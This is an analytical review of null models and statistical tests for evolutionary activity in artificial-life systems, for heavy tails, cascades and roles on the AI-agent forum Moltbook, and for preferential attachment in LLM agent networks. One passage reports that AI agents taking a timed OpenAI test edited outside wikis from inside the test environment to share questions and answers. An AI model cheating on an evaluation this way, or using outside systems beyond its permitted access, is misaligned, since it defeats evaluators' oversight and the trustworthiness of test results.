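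Echo passed the test only under some conditions. When agents rarely interacted and the tax on their resources was low, new activity was zero and mean activity was about the same as in the shadow. With frequent interactions and a higher tax, at the same mutation rate, both were significantly higher than in the shadow. Diversity was higher in the shadow because random selection doesn't weed out poor genotypes, so a wide variety of lineages is not a sign of adaptation.

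The same study found that the diversity of families in the fossil record had grown without apparent limit, unlike diversity in Echo. It used no shadow for the fossils, on the assumption that a family that leaves fossils at all has probably been well adapted. The fossil result depends heavily on that assumption. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley built a model without any selection in which diversity also kept growing until he stopped it, and its activity was identical to its shadow's.

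Bedau and Brown (1999), in *Visualizing Evolutionary Activity of Genotypes*, studied Evita, a system in which short computer programs copy themselves and compete for space. They measured a genotype's activity as its share of the population, added up over time. Excluding the genotype that started the run, the highest activity values in one run with selection were about a thousand times those in the matching run without selection. The starting genotype lasted about four times longer without selection, because no better genotype displaced it and its head start counted for more.

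In *Visualizing Waves of Evolutionary Activity of Alleles*, Bedau, Joshi and Lillie compared normal selection with random selection in an artificial stock market with ten traders, each with an evolving set of 100 forecasting rules. Under normal selection, every trader found the optimal rule around the middle of the run and then used it almost all the time. Under random selection, no rule persisted to nearly that extent. The traders' rules evolved separately, so their agreement is further evidence that the optimal rule had a real advantage, although all ten traded in the same market.

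### Shuffled growth in Ecolab

Ecolab tracks the populations of whole species, using equations for their growth and their effects on one another, while mutation adds new species. Its shadow therefore has to work differently. In *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, Standish applied each step's population changes to the shadow species in random order. If three species change by +6, +1 and -4, their shadows might change by -4, +6 and +1. Over time, each shadow species behaves like an average one. *Diversity Evolution* describes this as randomly mixing adaptive benefits. The method produces shuffled data, which is real data reordered to destroy one kind of dependence and keep the rest. Shuffled data can also help test whether agents coordinate.

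In Ecolab, whenever a species' population exceeds its shadow's, the species gains activity equal to the difference. Earlier Ecolab studies had used an arbitrary threshold of 10 individuals, but the real and shadow curves were nearly equal from 10 up to 50, where they crossed. A species at 30 would have passed the old threshold even though random shuffling produced that level about as often. Standish considered activity above 50 highly likely to come from adaptation.

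That conclusion may be slightly too strong, because Ecolab's shadow removes more than Echo's does. In Ecolab's equations, a species' growth depends on its current size, so large species tend to make large gains. Shuffling gives those gains to species of any size, which removes the rich-get-richer effect as well as selection. A species that was large only because it appeared early could therefore outgrow its shadow without being better adapted.

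### Flow-Lenia

In *Flow-Lenia*, Plantec, Hamon and colleagues (2025) studied patterns of matter that move around a grid according to rules carried by the matter itself. Each distinct set of rules counts as a species. When matter from several species flows into the same cell, one species' rules take over. The species that brings more matter has a better chance of taking over, so positive feedback is part of the system's physics.

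One of their measures, non-neutral activity, increases whenever a species' share of all matter rises between two recordings. The increase is the square of the rise multiplied by the total mass, so a jump from 10% to 30% adds 0.04 times the mass, while the same rise spread evenly over two intervals adds only 0.02 times. A stable share adds nothing. According to *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025), which uses a version without the mass factor, the measure filters out neutral drift, though its values depend on the interval between recordings.

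The filter can only be partial, because activity builds up even without selection. If 100 organisms replace themselves each generation by random copying, a genotype held by half of them typically gains or loses about five percentage points per generation. Each gain of that size adds 0.0025 to activity, before any mass factor, and losses subtract nothing. A run with random selection would show how much activity builds up this way, but Plantec and colleagues report no such run.

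The researchers instead compared three environments, using five seeds. The basic world had a fixed amount of matter. In the dissipative world, the simulation kept removing patches of matter and adding new random creatures. In the food world, creatures steadily lost mass and had to eat or take matter from others. Activity was highest in the dissipative world and lowest in the basic one, as the researchers had expected. But total mass varied in the dissipative and food worlds, and the activity measure depends directly on mass. When they divided activity by total mass, the ranking reversed. The basic world came first and the dissipative world a distant last, although the food world had roughly caught up with the basic one by the end. The original ranking had mostly reflected how much matter each world contained.

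Plantec and colleagues also took other patterns as signs of selection. The species' rules formed branching trees over time, and the number of species rose less than proportionally with the mutation rate. Neither pattern is decisive evidence of selection. Inheritance with mutation creates family trees under random selection too, and Rechtsteiner and Bedau's neutral populations spread out and formed clusters by chance. Limited space restricts the number of species even when all of them compete equally well.

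### Keeping the shadow close to the real run

A shadow run can become a poor control even if its births, deaths and mutation rates match the real run's. Channon pointed out in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* that the shadow gradually drifts away from the real population. After millions of steps, the genotypes in the real run may be closely clustered while those in the shadow are scattered, so the shadow no longer shows what random selection would do to the real population.

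Channon's own system, Geb, contains up to 400 agents with evolving neural networks. He changed the method by resetting the shadow to an exact copy of the real population every 1,000 steps. Between resets, the shadow evolved under random selection. A component gains a point if it survives the interval only in the real run, loses a point if it survives only in the shadow, and keeps the same score if it survives in both.

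The scores also provide a threshold. If a component makes no difference to survival, the real run and the shadow are interchangeable for that component, so its score should vary equally far above and below zero. The most negative score therefore indicates how high a score could rise by chance. No score in twenty runs fell below -30, so Channon required a score of at least 30. In a typical run, activity kept growing over eight million steps even after this correction, although five of the twenty runs effectively died out or stagnated.

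The revised test can miss adaptations as well. Some useful components in Geb have so many backup copies in each genotype that they survive long periods of random selection, during which they earn no points. Maley found a different problem in a model of coevolving hosts and parasites. A successful parasite creates pressure on hosts to evolve a defence, which soon makes the parasite's advantage useless, so strong selection produces turnover instead of longevity.

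### Neutral passengers

Useless traits can also pass the test by being inherited with useful ones, which geneticists call hitchhiking. *Example of "hitchhiking effect" in a haploid model* starts with a useful mutation in 0.5% of a population and a neutral variant in 20%. If the two are completely linked, the neutral variant spreads through the whole population. If inheritance separates them 5% of the time, the neutral variant becomes more common for a while and then stops spreading.

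In a shadow, the useful mutation has no advantage, so it can't carry the neutral variant with it. The neutral variant therefore does better in the real run than in the shadow, and the method wrongly counts it as an adaptation. Resetting the shadow doesn't solve this, because Channon's symmetry argument fails for a neutral component linked to a useful one.

The choice of component can also distort the count. In one Evita run, seven genotypes rose together because they shared a useful mutation. They differed only in an instruction that never ran, so counting whole genotypes recorded one adaptation as seven. The stock market study by Bedau and colleagues describes a movement rule that stayed in a population of bugs after they had stopped using it. A counter of the rule's age keeps rising after its use counter has stopped.

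An experimenter can separate a passenger from the trait that carries it by changing one and leaving the other alone. In Evita, researchers can read the code. One genotype that took over a run had "unrolled" its copying loop, so it needed three instructions instead of four to copy each instruction of its own code. This gave it an advantage of about 20% over its competitors.

### Persistence and skill

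Evita is an unusually easy case because its programs only reproduce. Bedau and Brown could therefore compare each genotype's persistence with the number of instructions it needed to copy itself. Genotypes that needed fewer instructions generally persisted more, but drift once let a genotype replace a slightly faster rival.

Persistence under selection may be weak evidence of skill at tasks other than copying. Selection in Evita often favoured programs that had lost instructions, since shorter programs copy faster, and a program that lost an ability unrelated to copying would have gained the same advantage. In Geb, Channon found it impossible in practice to identify new behaviours as they emerged, so the test could show that components were useful to their carriers but not what they were useful for. In one of his earlier runs, the only surviving species stopped reproducing and moving forward,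 and just turned and tried to kill. It remained the only species until he introduced a few agents from other runs, which quickly displaced it.

In a separate experiment, Plantec and colleagues optimized creatures for explicit tasks, either moving quickly in one direction or getting past obstacles, and scored their performance. They did not test the species that evolved in the three environments this way.

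## Heavy tails and roles on Moltbook, a social network of AI agents

Moltbook is an online forum modelled on Reddit. Its members are AI agents, which are programs that use a large language model to choose and carry out actions. Agents write posts in topic-based communities called submolts, comment on each other's posts and vote. Humans are meant only to watch. The site opened in late January 2026, and more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. Ning Li (2026) recounts in *The Moltbook Illusion* that some agents founded a religion called Crustafarianism, others published manifestos against humanity, and Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity".

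Researchers made similar claims. *Agents in the Wild* reports that agents spontaneously developed governance, economies and organized religion within three to five days, although it also describes their interaction as structurally hollow. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, found extreme inequality of attention and a hierarchy of roles within twelve days. They suggested a rich-get-richer effect because early accounts had collected more upvotes. But they did not correct for account age, and the oldest accounts would have the most upvotes even if every account gained them at the same constant rate.

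Moltbook's members are also less independent than their number suggests. Most run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that wakes an agent at intervals. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent then downloads an instruction file from Moltbook and follows its steps, such as checking the feed and perhaps commenting. Thousands of agents therefore follow the same instructions. Many also share an owner. The security firm Wiz found about 17,000 people behind 1.5 million registered agents. A security hole also let humans post as any of these agents.

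### Testing for a power law

A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, but several other distributions look almost straight too. The main alternative is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of size follows a bell curve. Its line steepens by 2.3/σ² for each tenfold increase in size, where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. If σ is 3, the slope changes by only 0.26 for each tenfold increase, which is easy to miss by eye.

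The standard test comes from Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman, who published it in 2009. It has four steps:

1. Pick a cutoff, since usually only the tail follows a power law, and estimate the exponent from the n values above it. For continuous data the estimate is 1 + n/Σ ln(x/cutoff). With a cutoff of 100 and values of 100, 200, 400 and 800, the logarithms add up to 4.16 and the exponent is 1.96.
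2. Repeat this for every possible cutoff. Keep the one that gives the smallest D, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the data and the fitted law.
3. Simulate many datasets from the fitted law, taking values below the cutoff from the real data, and refit each one from scratch. The p-value is the share of simulated datasets whose gap is at least as large as the real one. A p-value of 0.1 or less counts against the power law.
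4. Calculate how probable the data are under the power law and under each alternative, and test whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

One alternative is the truncated power law, which falls off exponentially at the largest sizes, perhaps because a thread runs out of readers. It includes the pure power law as a special case, so it can never fit worse. The comparison therefore tests whether it improves the fit by more than chance would.

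*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from Moltbook's first eight months. In the launch phase, the number of comments per post was consistent with a pure power law with an exponent of about 2.0. Over the full period, the fitted exponent was 2.22 for posts with at least 100 comments, but a lognormal or truncated power law fit better. The paper concludes that some early regularities were transient. Part of the change could be statistical, because a shorter period contains fewer very long threads, which makes a bend in the tail harder to detect.

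The tail also depends on which posts researchers exclude. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia left out 33,578 posts that spam bots had flooded. These made up 0.8% of all posts but held about half of all stored comments.

In *MoltGraph*, Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026) fitted power laws to the number of links per node in three Moltbook networks and got exponents from 1.95 to 2.83. The p-values were between 0.00 and 0.02, so hardly any simulated dataset deviated from its fitted power law as much as the real data did. The researchers call the networks heavy-tailed but advise caution about claiming a pure power law.

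### Several mechanisms give an exponent of 2

Even a perfect fit would not identify the cause. If the number of comments in a thread is multiplied by a random factor every hour, the logarithm of that number is a sum of random numbers. Such a sum tends towards a bell curve, so the sizes of threads of the same age tend towards a lognormal distribution.

Suppose instead that every thread doubles each hour but has a 50% chance of ending before each doubling. Half of all threads double at least once, a quarter at least twice, and so on. The share of threads above a given size therefore halves whenever that size doubles. This is a power law with exponent 2, the same exponent as Moltbook's at launch. A change in how threads end could therefore turn a power law into a lognormal without any change in the agents.

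Multiplicative growth is still a form of positive feedback, because larger threads gain more comments. Random typing produces an approximate power law without any feedback. If a monkey presses 26 letter keys and a space bar independently and with equal probability, each extra letter makes the number of possible words 26 times larger and each word 27 times rarer. The resulting distribution of word frequencies has an exponent of 1 + ln 26/ln 27, or about 1.99.

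Telling such mechanisms apart requires a record of what each agent could see when it made a choice. Moltbook's archives lack one, but De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, found one elsewhere. In May and June 2026, AI agents taking a timed OpenAI test discovered that they could edit some small German wikis from inside the test environment, and used the wikis to pass on questions and answers. An agent new to a wiki could find existing pages only through a list of recent edits or by guessing a page's name.

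An agent's chance of choosing a page was close to that page's share of the last 100 edits. Among pages that similar numbers of agents had already used, agents were about eight times as likely to choose one with ten recent edits as one with a single recent edit. Among equally visible pages, the chance roughly doubled once a page had a few authors and then stayed flat. Recent edits attract more edits because each edit puts the page back at the top of the list. This differs from preferential attachment, in which all past popularity counts.

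The researchers then simulated agents that created a page 26% of the time and otherwise picked one of the last 100 edits at random, regardless of what the page contained. In the simulation, 8.4% of pages attracted at least ten agents, compared with 9.7% on the wiki, and 0.5% attracted at least 40, compared with 0.7%. The agents on the wiki may still have been acting sensibly, since a note is most useful where others are looking.

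De Marzo, Marin and Garcia attribute the patterns on Moltbook to agents that follow majorities and prefer popular content. That may be right, but the distribution of thread sizes can't establish it.

### Shared phrases

Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, tried to measure coordination directly, using about three weeks of activity by 90,704 agents. They identified 10,323 "information cascades", in which something appears to spread from agent to agent, and fitted a power law with exponent 2.57 to the cascade sizes.

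The power-law fit covers only cascades of size 104 or more. The power law clearly beat an exponential and narrowly beat a lognormal (p = 0.03), but the comparison with a truncated power law was inconclusive. Yee and Koh interpret the small gap between data and curve (D = 0.020) as a good fit, but they report no p-value from simulated datasets.

The definition of a cascade is a more serious problem. Any phrase of two to five words counts if at least two agents used it, and 10,000 of the 10,323 cascades were textual. The round number suggests that the search stopped at a preset limit. People who have never read each other's writing share thousands of short phrases, such as "one of the". If each agent independently had a one in a thousand chance of using some phrase, about 91 of the 90,704 agents would use it without any copying. Phrase frequencies in ordinary language are heavy-tailed, so cascade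 sizes would be too.

Cascade sizes cannot be used to detect copying. Shuffling the dates on all the posts would make the supposed order of spread meaningless, but every cascade would keep the same posts and therefore the same size.

A suitable null model would consist of independent writers who match Moltbook's agents in everything except contact with each other:

- The same number of agents run on the same mix of language models, with the same personality files and the same grouping under owners.
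- They receive Moltbook's instruction files as these stood on each date.
- Each agent writes as many posts as its counterpart, of the same length and on the same submolt topics, but never sees another agent's text.
- The same program then extracts shared phrases and fits their sizes.

If this produced a similar exponent and similar numbers of large cascades, the original result would not be evidence of spreading. Any excess on the real Moltbook would need further study. The archive doesn't record which language model each agent used, so researchers would have to run the comparison with their own agents.

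The instruction files are worth keeping because agents take the same phrases from them. References to "my human" appeared in 17.2% of posts before a shutdown in early February. Ning Li traced the phrase to Moltbook's own file, which included the suggestion to "share something you helped your human with today".

Yee and Koh also modeled when agents adopt a phrase. In one model, agents became more likely to adopt a phrase as exposures increased, though each exposure added less. In another, which followed 100 cascades, each extra exposure was associated with a 47% lower rate of adoption. The researchers interpret both results as saturation. Differences between agents could also explain the lower rate, much as lasting differences between women can look like an effect of past employment in Heckman's data. Agents inclined to use a phrase do so early, so those left after many exposures mostly post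 rarely or write about other things. A better test would compare agents active at the same hour with and without the phrase in their feeds.

### Clusters and roles

Yee and Koh looked for roles by describing each agent's network position with five numbers, including how many links it sent and received, and grouping agents with similar numbers. The best grouping had six clusters and a silhouette score of 0.91. For each agent, the score is (b - a)/max(a, b), where a is the average distance to members of its own cluster and b is the average distance to members of the nearest other cluster. An agent at distance 1 from its own cluster and 10 from the next scores 0.9.

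One cluster held 84,822 agents, or 93.5% of the total. The other five held 4,482, 1,322, 66, 11 and 1. Yee and Koh acknowledge that the huge, uniform cluster inflates the score. A heavy tail alone could produce such a result. For example, grouping people by wealth would put nearly everyone in one tight cluster and a few billionaires far away, but the clusters wouldn't reveal people's occupations. Repeating the analysis on simulated agents that differed only in how active they were would show what score to expect without any roles.

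Resampling the agents produced nearly the same clusters each time. This shows that the clustering method is stable, but not that the agents specialized, which would mean lasting differences in behaviour. Testing for specialization would require sorting agents by their behaviour in their first ten days and checking whether they kept the same positions afterwards.

A second classification labelled 8.4% of agents "initiators" because they posted often relative to how much they commented. Some agents with few recorded actions will fit this label by chance. For example, if every agent had a 30% chance of posting and a 70% chance of commenting each time it acted, 9% of agents with only two recorded actions would have only posts.

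The roles that Price and colleagues found, with some agents giving attention and others receiving it, depend partly on how they collected the data. They had only top-level comments, so when a post's author replied to a commenter, the reply did not count as a link back. About 1% of links in their network were reciprocated. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), which also counts replies to comments, reports that 19.7% were reciprocated.

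### Working together

Yee and Koh's most direct test of ability concerns technical discussions. They identified 164 collaborations, which they defined as discussions with at least three agents and five comments that lasted at least half an hour. They scored the quality of each by whether it contained code, whether the code was valid and included tests, and how substantial the comments seemed. The collaborations scored 0.88 standard deviations lower than single-agent threads of similar length in the same submolts.

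The researchers warn that long discussions with many participants probably concern harder problems, so the comparison may reflect the difficulty of the problems more than the effect of working together. The score also penalizes useful discussions that need no code. Giving the same problems to single agents and to groups would remove the difference in difficulty.

Eleven of the 164 collaborations counted as successful. These averaged 21 participants, compared with 9.4 for the rest, which Yee and Koh take as a hint that cooperation may need a critical mass. But larger groups also have more chances to include someone who posts code. If each participant independently had a 5% chance of posting code, the chance that at least one would do so is 37% in a group of nine and 66% in a group of 21.

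### Rewired networks

Two very active agents will often appear in the same threads just because each posts in so many. Researchers can allow for this with degree-preserving random networks, where an agent's degree is its number of links. Suppose agent A has replied to B, and C has replied to D. Swapping the targets makes A reply to D and C reply to B, and all four agents keep the same number of incoming and outgoing links. Many thousands of these swaps randomize who replied to whom. Repeating the procedure gives a range of values for any network measure, which can be compared with the real network's value.

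*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) compares a network of 17,417 agents and 161,320 links from the first days of Moltbook with rewired versions of it. The largest connected group held about the same share of agents in the real and rewired networks, so differences in activity explain its size. But the real network split more clearly into communities and had a higher clustering coefficient, the proportion of connected trios that form closed triangles.

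Hou and Ji also found that nearly every pattern linking three agents, including triangles, was rarer than in the rewired networks. Clustering can still be higher, because it is a proportion, and a proportion can rise while both of its counts fall. The pattern counts also came from a random sample of 5,000 agents.

These results rule out activity levels as the whole explanation for the network's structure, but they don't show that the agents formed relationships, because rewiring also scrambles the timing and topics of replies. On the real site, agents that wake in the same half-hour see the same new posts, and agents interested in cryptocurrency meet in the same submolts. Allowing swaps only between replies made in the same submolt and hour would preserve these patterns. The method also can't explain the heavy tail, since every rewired network has the same heavy tail as the original.

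### Tests for mutual influence

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested whether votes change what agents write. They divided each agent's posts into consecutive groups of, for example, ten, and measured whether the agent's next posts moved towards the best-rated 30% of each group and away from the worst-rated 30%. As a null model, they shuffled the ratings within each group, which keeps the agent's natural drift but breaks the link between ratings and content. The real and shuffled results almost completely overlapped.

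They also compared an agent's posts before and after it commented on another agent's post. Its later posts moved no closer to that post than to random posts from the same day. These results are averages, so they could hide a few agents that do learn. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites other research reporting that agents do shift their content towards upvoted patterns.

The most influential agents also changed from day to day, whereas lock-in would keep the same agents influential. But this turnover may have occurred because accounts left. Price and colleagues found that the median time between an account's first and last recorded actions was about two and a half minutes.

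Zerhoudi and colleagues describe the agents as having no persistent memory between sessions, which would explain why they would not adapt to each other. The agents did respond to changes in their instruction files. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the files to date six changes and compared activity before and after each one. New rate limits and content filters changed behaviour immediately, and a redesigned heartbeat file halved the number of daily posts. Advice to upvote good posts had no effect until it became an explicit step in the checklist. An abrupt site-wide change that looks like a phase transition in the society may therefore come from an edited file.

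*MoltGraph* shows how easily popularity can be mistaken for coordination. By default, Mukherjee and colleagues counted an episode as coordinated if at least five agents commented on or upvoted the same item within about ten minutes. Posts with such episodes, which the researchers identified partly from spam flags, received 506% more early engagement than similar posts without them. But those comments and upvotes are themselves engagement, so popular posts are more likely to qualify even if every agent acts independently. The researchers present the figure as an association, not as an effect of coordination.

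### Posting rhythm and human prompting

Ning Li tried to separate autonomous agents from those that humans were prompting. Li assumed that an agent running on its heartbeat posts at regular intervals, while a human may intervene at any time. For each agent, Li calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between posts divided by their mean. Li took a value below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and a value above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% fell into the autonomous range, 54.8% into the human range and the rest in between.

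These thresholds can misclassify a fully automatic agent. If an agent wakes exactly every four hours and posts with probability p each time, its coefficient is √(1 - p), so it counts as autonomous only if it posts on more than three-quarters of its visits. Random skipping can't push the coefficient above 1, but one long gap can. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours during the study, and Li's stated procedure uses all the intervals between an agent's posts, including any that span the outage. An agent with nineteen intervals of four hours and one of 44 has a coefficient of 1.45, well within the human range.

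*Autoreflection* (2026) lists other causes of irregular posting, including replies to mentions, rate limits and a laptop shutting down. A human can also influence when an agent posts without influencing what it writes. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) scheduled its own Moltbook agents every 20 minutes and sometimes restarted them by hand after technical failures. Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, looked for the four-hour cycle often attributed to Moltbook and found at most weak evidence of a shared rhythm. However, agents that started at different times could each keep a regular schedule without producing a shared rhythm.

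In an earlier version of the paper, Li reported that agents with irregular timing also posted more promotional content and more often had owners with no Twitter followers. The later version used more data and scored content without a language model, and it found no significant association between timing and either content or ownership. It therefore relies on the shutdown, after which every owner had to reconnect their agents. Li reports that 87.7% of the agents posting in the first six hours were irregular, and concludes that human-operated agents returned first. But agents that posted both before and after the shutdown have a long gap in their records, and the gap itself makes them look irregular. Elsewhere, the paper states that heartbeat-driven agents resumed before human operators did.

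Li also traced six viral themes, such as claims of consciousness and Crustafarianism, to the first agents that posted them. None came from a clearly autonomous agent, which Li treats as evidence that humans were behind them. Only four of the six originators had enough posts to classify. If 15.3% of agents are autonomous, there is about a 51% chance that four agents picked at random would include no autonomous ones.

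The evidence of manipulation is much stronger for comments. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments in Li's first dataset, almost all of them on 5 February. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. Li concluded that one person controlled all four, but their comments were varied enough that there may have been several operators. Either way, much of the inequality in commenting that week came from a few automated scripts.

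## AI agents choosing whom to consult: popularity against ability

Moltbook's archives can't show why a few agents attract most of the attention, but in an experiment researchers can control which agents meet. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) describes networks of language-model agents that form links while answering questions or debating. No agent can answer a question alone, because a full answer needs five snippets of text and each agent holds only one.

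They call an agent type's dominance capability-aligned if stronger models become central in the network, and capability-misaligned if equal or weaker models do. They also call the misaligned case a glass-ceiling effect, after the invisible barriers that keep some groups of people out of senior positions.

### How the networks grow

Each network has two types of agent, which differ in their language model, in the role their prompt gives them, or in both. It starts with two agents of each type and no links. A controlling program then runs 100 steps, each of which works as follows:

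1. The program picks an event. With probability 1/4 a newcomer approaches existing agents, with probability 1/4 existing agents approach a newcomer, and otherwise existing agents approach each other. Newcomers are equally likely to be of either type.
2. For each of three approaches, the program selects the existing agents involved. It first draws a type, favouring the one with more accumulated communication, and then picks any agent of that type at random.
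3. The approaching agent writes a paragraph to persuade the other to collaborate.
4. The other agent refuses or accepts. If it accepts, it grants the link some amount of text, extra rounds of discussion and reasoning effort. These amounts are the link's weight.
5. The program rescales the weights so that every step adds the same total.

Since only half of the steps add an agent, a network has about 54 agents at the end on average.

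The second step is a rich-get-richer rule. In the long run, a type's chance of selection is 0.8 times its share of past communication plus 0.2 times its share of the agents. A type with 70% of the communication and half of the agents therefore gets 66% of the selections.

Preferential attachment between types is thus partly built into the program. The agents don't produce it by choosing whoever is already popular, because the published prompts contain no record of anyone's past links. An agent that receives a pitch sees the pitch, the amounts requested, and the sender's identifier, role, model name and snippet. Zhang and Krishnamurthy acknowledge that the program's rule and the agents' decisions both shape the hierarchy.

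### One equilibrium for each type

In Pólya's urn, a colour's share has no tendency to rise or fall, so early luck determines where it settles. In these networks, new agents of both types keep arriving, and each type's chance of selection depends partly on how many agents it has. If all links had equal weight, a type with 70% of the communication would get an average of only 62% in the next step. Its share would fall towards 50%, the only level at which a type's expected share in the next step equals its current share.

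If agents give one type heavier links, the balance point moves. Zhang and Krishnamurthy prove that, under their assumptions, each type's share still converges to a single equilibrium, whatever happened early on. But they assume that the average dynamics have exactly one stable equilibrium, which already gives most of this result.

The paper also gives a condition that would guarantee this. With the experiment's settings, 1.6 times the largest expected link weight must be below 1. But the weights must average 1 for each step to add one unit of communication, so the largest is at least 1 and the condition can't hold. The conclusion may still be true, as it is when all weights are equal, but the proof doesn't establish it for these experiments.

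Even with a single equilibrium, 100 steps are too few to erase the effects of early luck. Under equal weights, a 70–30 split at step 10 would on average shrink only to about 57–43 by step 100.

The theorem also doesn't predict which individuals become prominent. Within a type, the program picks agents at random, so an agent's popularity doesn't affect its chance of selection. Older agents still receive more communication because they have had more opportunities to be picked. With equal weights, each founding agent would receive about 3.9 units of communication by the end, compared with about 1.4 for an agent that arrived at step 50.

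### The missing control

Zhang and Krishnamurthy find that a few of their agents have far more links than would be expected in a random graph. But the nodes in a standard random graph don't differ in age, so growth alone could explain some of the difference.

A better null model would keep the arrivals and the selection rule but give every link the same weight. Alternatively, it could shuffle the recorded weights among the links, keeping the mix of heavy and light links but removing any connection between a link's weight and who wrote the pitch. Neither version gives any type a built-in advantage, so if the same type leads in run after run of the real experiment, the agents' decisions must be favouring it.

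The size of the lead is harder to interpret, because the program's selection rule also affects it. Suppose agents weight one type's pitches 1.5 times as heavily as the other's. The favoured type would get about 55% of the communication granted to pitches if the program selected both types equally often, but about 62% under the actual selection rule. Running the experiment with equal selection would show how much of the lead comes from the agents' preferences and how much from the selection rule.

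### Larger models and assigned roles

Zhang and Krishnamurthy measure a type's influence by dividing the communication granted to its pitches by the communication it grants to others. A type can therefore score highly by being persuasive or by granting others little communication.

In comparisons of larger and smaller models from the GPT, Gemini and Llama families, the larger model usually had more influence, although the gap varied between tasks and model pairs. Proprietary models generally had more influence than open ones in three comparisons across families.

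These results fit with agents recognizing ability, but the prompts name the model behind each pitch, so an agent might prefer GPT-4.1 to GPT-4.1 mini because of the name. Hiding the names, or swapping them while keeping the models in place, would test this. Also, "stronger" here means a newer or larger model, not one that had done better on the task in a solo test.

Assigned roles strongly affected how much influence agents had. When all agents ran on the same Gemini model, Explainers had more influence than Verifiers, Proponents more than Opponents, and Comprehensive Analysts more than Selective Analysts. The same roles generally led when all agents ran on a GPT model. When the researchers gave the less influential roles the stronger Gemini model, agents on the weaker model still dominated. In the debates, for example, agents on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite dominated those on Gemini 3.5 Flash.

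This comparison is the most informative because it tests the effect of role against that of model. It shows that an agent's role can matter more than its model in whether others consult it. It does not show that the agents chose badly, because an Explainer may be more useful than a Verifier when every agent is missing four-fifths of the evidence.

The researchers also tested whether their equations could predict how the types' shares change. They trained a small model on the agents' recorded decisions, used it to estimate the average link weights, and compared the predicted shares with 50 simulated cases of 100 steps for each of two model pairs. The mean squared relative error was 10.4% for the GPT pair and 13.2% for the Gemini pair, and the mean absolute relative error was 9.9% and 11.0%, respectively.

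An error of 10% on a share of 50% is five percentage points. But a mean *squared* error of 10.4% corresponds to a typical error of about 32%, so some predictions must have been far off, perhaps early in a run when a share can be close to zero. The equations were also not compared with a simple forecast, such as a constant 50%, so the errors don't show how much the equations contribute.

### What central agents pass on

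Zhang and Krishnamurthy tested how prominence affects answers by freezing the finished networks and letting the agents exchange information for five rounds on each of 50 questions. False claims and truthful evidence both spread to more of the network when they started with central agents than when they started at the edge. All the agents ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the difference can't be due to central agents having a better model.

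*Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar effect in groups where every agent runs on the same small model and clues are spread among them. Accuracy was 0.09 when agents read only the most heavily weighted peers, and 0.73 when they read more widely. In one example, an agent copied a wrong answer after reading only the hub's message, then corrected it after reading two other agents' clues. The hub was as able as the other agents but didn't have all the information.

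Zhang and Krishnamurthy then weakened the dominant type by subtracting a fixed amount from the weight of each link it sent to the other type. Across 50 tasks in each setting, this modestly improved answers when the dominant type was not the more reliable one, and made them worse when it was.

The amount subtracted is called a preferential-attachment coefficient, but it mainly reduces how much one type hears from the other and affects the program's selection rule only indirectly. The result therefore shows when hearing from the dominant type is useful, but it doesn't isolate the effect of popularity feedback. A more direct test would make the selection rule depend less on past communication.

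*Information Diffusion and Preferential Attachment in a Network of Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, replaced popularity with a measure of quality. Agents graded their neighbours' answers, and a central program used the grades to rewire the network. This was more useful than rewiring by network position alone.

### When agents can see popularity

Popularity can also influence agents directly if they see it. In *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) grew networks from four nodes to 1,500. For each new node, a language model chose which nodes to link to from a random sample of 10 or 50 existing ones. Because the sample was random, popular nodes were no more likely to appear in it. In the basic version, the model was given only meaningless names and each node's number of links.

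All four models tested came close to always choosing the best-connected members. This is much stronger than ordinary preferential attachment, in which a member's chance of gaining the next link is proportional to the links it already has. If four members have 7, 6, 4 and 2 links, preferential attachment gives the first a 37% chance of the next link, while a rule that always picks the best-connected member gives it 100%. The researchers repeated each experiment 30 times.

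These choices can't reflect ability, because the members had none. They also don't show that the models favor popularity for its own sake, since Mehdizadeh and Hilbert point out that link counts were the only information the models had. When the researchers added an attribute such as age or political orientation, the models' choices depended on both similarity and popularity. Political orientation had the strongest effect.

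*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of showing popularity and sorting by it in a version of the Music Lab with 13 language models. Showing recommendation counts made outcomes less predictable for every model, and sorting songs by those counts made outcomes even less predictable for 12 of the 13.

As with Moltbook's comment threads, the shape of the final network doesn't reveal which process produced it. In a 2023 experiment by De Marzo and colleagues, language models chose friends from a list of link counts. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reran the experiment without the counts, and agents instead chose friends after one-to-one conversations. The tail exponent was 1.90 with the counts and 2.13 without them, a difference well within the statistical uncertainty.

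### Varying ability and position separately

A test can separate popularity from ability only if it sets each one independently. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) fixed ability in advance in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* A language model had to pass each of 50 arithmetic questions to one of two peers, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. The model could see how often it had used each peer and how often that peer had been right. The researchers ran the experiment 30 times for each of three models, including GPT-5.

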